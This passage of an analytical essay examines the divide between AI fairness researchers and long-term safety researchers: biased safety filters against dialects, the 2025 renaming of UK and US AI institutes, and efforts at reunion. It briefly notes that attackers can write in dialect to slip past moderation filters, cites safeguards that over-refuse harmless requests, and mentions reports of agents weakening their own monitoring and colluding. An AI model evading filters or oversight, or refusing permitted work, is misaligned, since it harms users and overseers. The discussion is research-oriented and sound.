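Nobody can measure the effects of the separation, because nobody can observe what would have happened if fairness and long-term safety researchers had stayed together. Anyone who claims that the separation caused a loss or gain therefore needs to explain how it could have done so and give an example. Even then, something else may have been responsible. For instance, fairness researchers may have neglected a problem because they were short of money, rather than because they had stopped meeting alignment researchers.

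### Repeated work

People who don't read each other's work may solve the same problem twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. They warned that researchers in one field could "rediscover" the other's tools without citing them, but did not count how often this happened.

AI companies seem to have borrowed the idea of documenting models with cards from fairness researchers, rather than reinvented it. Around 2018, fairness researchers including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell proposed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, and model cards, which record what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. AI companies now publish much longer "system cards" with new models, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged model cards as an inspiration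 in its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Long-term safety researchers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Auditing is a better example. Fairness researchers had already argued over what happens when a company helps pay for its own audit, as Pymetrics did. People who test models for dangerous capabilities face a similar problem, because they often depend on the developer for access. Among papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed whether public overseers had enough knowledge and legal power, compared with one of the 21 from ethics. Ethics researchers had useful experience, but they raised the subject more often in papers that attacked the safety field (seven of 26), so safety researchers were most likely to come across that experience there.

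### Conflicts between safeguards

Xu, Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Washington showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that a safeguard could make a language model worse for minorities. They tested four ways to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing slurs, threats and other toxic language. All four worked, but they also made the model worse at handling harmless text.

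The researchers measured part of this damage by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as unsure of each next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without a second method, whose strength could be adjusted, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the English typical of white Americans. With that method at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high. Because that setting is extreme, the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size. Online workers who compared the models' writing also found that detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

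The cause was the training data. The people who labelled comments as toxic or harmless often misjudged African-American English because they did not know it well. Many truly toxic comments were also aimed at minorities, so the names of those minorities became associated with abuse. A model trained on these labels to avoid toxic language also learned to avoid the dialect and the names. Xu and colleagues gave the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

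Researchers had noticed part of this problem before the public quarrel. Maarten Sap, who co-wrote the paper, had reported bias in toxicity labels with other colleagues in 2019. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined whether detoxified models could still handle text about different groups and text written by their members. If the separation did harm here, it probably did so by delaying repairs, since similar faults kept appearing in newer safeguards.

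One of these is the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models preferred the better of two answers. Rewriting the questions and answers in African-American English lowered accuracy by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. When the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model preferred the answer that gave the number.

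Some of the reported bias may come from the program that used fixed rules to rewrite texts in African-American English. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the program's version. When the researchers used pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 gave slightly higher scores to African-American English.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, though it flagged fewer in Jamaican English. It rated a description of an unmade bed and a laptop 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African-American English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead let more harmful requests through in two of the dialects. It caught 30.0% in standard English, but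 3.1 percentage points fewer in African-American English and 4.6 fewer in Jamaican English. Security researchers would care about this result as much as fairness researchers, because attackers can learn to write in dialect to get past the filter.

A language model wrote the dialect requests, so they may differ from what speakers would type. Kim and colleagues checked that the requests had kept their meaning and that random spelling mistakes did not produce the same pattern. They removed the gap by retraining the first type of filter on equal numbers of examples from each variety of English. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues had used on photographs, also helped, but mainly because it trained the filter on a balanced mix of examples.

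Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that chatbots' safeguards generally reduced helpfulness more in five other languages than in English, and in many cases also gave weaker protection against harmful requests in those languages. To measure helpfulness, they compared four chatbots with copies whose tendency to refuse had been largely removed. They asked both versions harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Even when both versions answered, the safeguarded one often left out useful detail.

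Safeguards do not always make such differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared a small Llama model with an uncensored version on questions in African-American English. Accuracy hardly changed, but the uncensored model simplified its answers more, which suggests that the safeguards had limited how much the model adjusted its style to the dialect. Safeguards can also hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models spoke relatively well of African Americans when race was mentioned but judged speakers harshly when only their dialect suggested their race.

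The separation does not explain all of this. Much of the research came from language processing, where people publish on both fairness and safety, and English dominated the training data before the dispute began. The separation probably mattered most when a team measured only a safeguard's average performance and had nobody who thought to ask about dialects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. The studies above are a start, but they mainly cover language.

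### Competition for lawmakers' attention

Suppose 30 of 100 legislators would vote for a law against biased algorithms, and a different 30 for a law against catastrophic risks. Each bill would fail alone, but a combined bill would start with 60 votes and pass if fewer than ten of those legislators rejected it because of the other half. But if the bill on catastrophic risks already had 55 votes, adding the rules on bias would make it fail if they lost at least five more votes than they gained. Whether a quarrel weakens both groups therefore depends on how popular each cause is and how much its supporters dislike the other.

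The quarrel also gave opponents of regulation a chance to side with one group against the other. In June 2023, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell) publicly debated Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on whether AI posed an existential risk. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Melanie Mitchell as an AI ethicist, and calls their partnership awkward. A listener might have concluded that people worried about present harms sided with those who wanted AI companies left alone.

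One debate is weak evidence that the split did political harm. Later that year, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley declaration covered both kinds of danger. Roytburg and Miller wrote that policy frameworks increasingly mirrored the division between safety and ethics, but they studied research papers and did not test this claim.

### Questions each group could ask

With their own conference, FAccT, fairness researchers could more easily ask whether a system should be built at all. Engineers often find that question unhelpful. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", according to which calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to change how anyone trains a model. A committee of engineers might have rejected a paper for that reason. At FAccT, researchers could recommend that a court or employer not use a model.

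Long-term safety researchers were slower than fairness researchers to call for less AI. According to Häggström, they more or less treated talk of slowing development as taboo until about 2022 because they feared looking like Luddites. By then, fairness researchers had been questioning whole categories of product for years. Having their own conference probably made this easier for fairness researchers, but it was not essential, since Crawford and Calo had already made the case in *Nature* in 2016.

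Long-term safety researchers gained the freedom to study problems that had not yet harmed anyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list several problems that appeared almost only in safety papers, including secret cooperation between AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. Reviewers who wanted evidence of harm to people would have seen little value in such papers. Following Raji and Dobbe's advice to start from real accidents would also have ruled out research on off switches in 2016, ten years before OpenAI reported agents that weakened their own monitoring.

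This gain is also easy to exaggerate. The 2016 papers on off switches and learned goals appeared at a workshop that long-term safety researchers shared with others, so this research did not need a separate forum to begin. The forum made the work easier to continue, but the researchers heard less from people who might have doubted that the problem was real.

Each group also saw governments adopt policies close to its concerns. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary of the results. In November 2023, Britain opened an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. A narrow demand can be easier to turn into a rule because it is clear what the auditor or institute should check. But New York City passed its law before the public quarrel, and the British institute was meant to address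 more than one group's concerns. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

### The British and American institutes in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its main subjects would be chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

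Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. He kept long-term safety as a concern, citing the International AI Safety Report and writing that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

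The government played down how much had changed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, which the UK government repeated when it launched the institute. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the original mission also included "sociotechnical infrastructure", a term that fairness researchers would have recognised. Either the institute's work on bias was going to shrink, or it had never been as important as the government suggested. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned".

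The United States also dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

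Much of the testing was to continue. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission with support from both parties.

A fairness researcher could object to Lutnick's word "demonstrable", because an auditor can already show that a lender turns away too many good borrowers from one group. Loss of control over a future machine is much harder to show. Read literally, the American priorities put security ahead of both fairness and long-term safety, while the British ones explicitly left out only fairness.

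A joint front might have done better in Britain. If the researchers the institute relied on had treated bias as part of safety, Kyle would have found it harder to present the two as separate jobs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for defining AI safety without a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. A government that accepted their definition would have needed another reason to exclude bias.

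The opposite case is stronger in the United States, where the new administration opposed regulation more generally. Long-term safety researchers might have lost their institute if they had insisted that it act against discrimination. Both countries had also changed governments since 2023, and both new governments wanted faster economic growth from AI. Fortune (2025) noted their similar tone. United researchers would still have faced governments with these aims. Fairness and long-term safety groups had already signed a joint statement at the Bletchley summit, but it did not bind the next British government.

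### Attempts at reunion

Some researchers tried to reunite the groups. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell helped found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described it as an attempt to create communities with expertise in both fields. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members and recommended shared research programmes and meetings.

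But AIES had offered a shared meeting since 2018, and it mostly put fairness and alignment in separate sessions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that groups can share a conference and still misunderstand each other. Papers by people who had previously worked in only one field would be a better sign of the association's success.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, combined the subjects in one document. Its 2025 edition discussed bias and loss of control together under malfunctions. This gave bias a place in an official account of AI safety, but it also treated discrimination mainly as a fault in a system, which is close to what Dobbe criticised in his reply. Kyle cited the report in his letter but did not keep the subjects together.

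Häggström argued for a political alliance in his 2026 chapter. In a 2024 draft, he described three possible alliances among the ethics, safety and accelerationist camps. The ethics and accelerationist camps could combine against safety, as in the June 2023 debate. The safety and accelerationist camps could combine against ethics, which is how Émile Torres sees the existing situation. Häggström preferred an alliance of ethics and safety against accelerationism, because both camps want developers to proceed with caution.

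Like other critics of the distraction argument, Häggström thinks that more attention for safety need not mean less for ethics. He also advised safety researchers to talk less about distant generations and more about the danger to people alive today, which would remove one cause of disagreement without requiring anyone to change their estimate of the risk.

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, was less diplomatic about his proposed allies. He found that calls for the other group to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, and he offered what he called speculative psychological reasons for their doubts about extinction. One was that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with the idea of a disaster that would kill everyone. He also accused Gebru and Torres of misquoting Geoffrey Hinton by cutting the end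 of a sentence, where Hinton said that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention. The complaint about the quote is fair if the cut changed Hinton's meaning. The psychological explanation is less useful because it gives ethics researchers no reason to change their minds.

Häggström ended with an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". This is a good reason to work together on chatbots that ignore their instructions, but it applies poorly to a bank that controls its model perfectly and uses it to exploit poor customers. Many fairness researchers object partly to the company's control itself.

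Torres doubts the alliance for another reason. According to Häggström, Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström admitted that the behaviour of the leading companies partly supports this expectation, since their heads signed the statement on extinction and kept building more capable models. But this is evidence about the companies, and many long-term safety researchers do not work for them.

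### The case for staying apart

Some people reject the idea of reunion because they do not think the groups were ever united. A critic whose post OODA Loop republished called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. Bristow and colleagues also objected to dividing everyone into two camps, but because they hoped to prevent an us-against-them conflict. If they are right, someone can cooperate on one question and disagree on the next without changing sides.

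Separate groups can also catch more faults. Suppose two groups of reviewers each miss 20% of the dangerous faults in a system. Both will miss the same fault only 4% of the time if their oversights are independent, but may do so up to 20% of the time if they have learned to look for the same things in the same way. A merged field could therefore get along better but miss more faults. Separate groups have this advantage only if somebody combines their lists of faults, which is unlikely when most papers never refer to the other field.

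Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this argument. They think merging the communities or their philosophies may be neither possible nor desirable, and that open confrontation can show whose evidence counts and who gets to decide. They also warn that one group may borrow the other's language to hide that its own work has not changed. They therefore recommend cooperating on particular problems. Kim and colleagues' filter is a suitable problem because it blocked harmless requests from some speakers, and researchers could repair it without agreeing about the probability of extinction.
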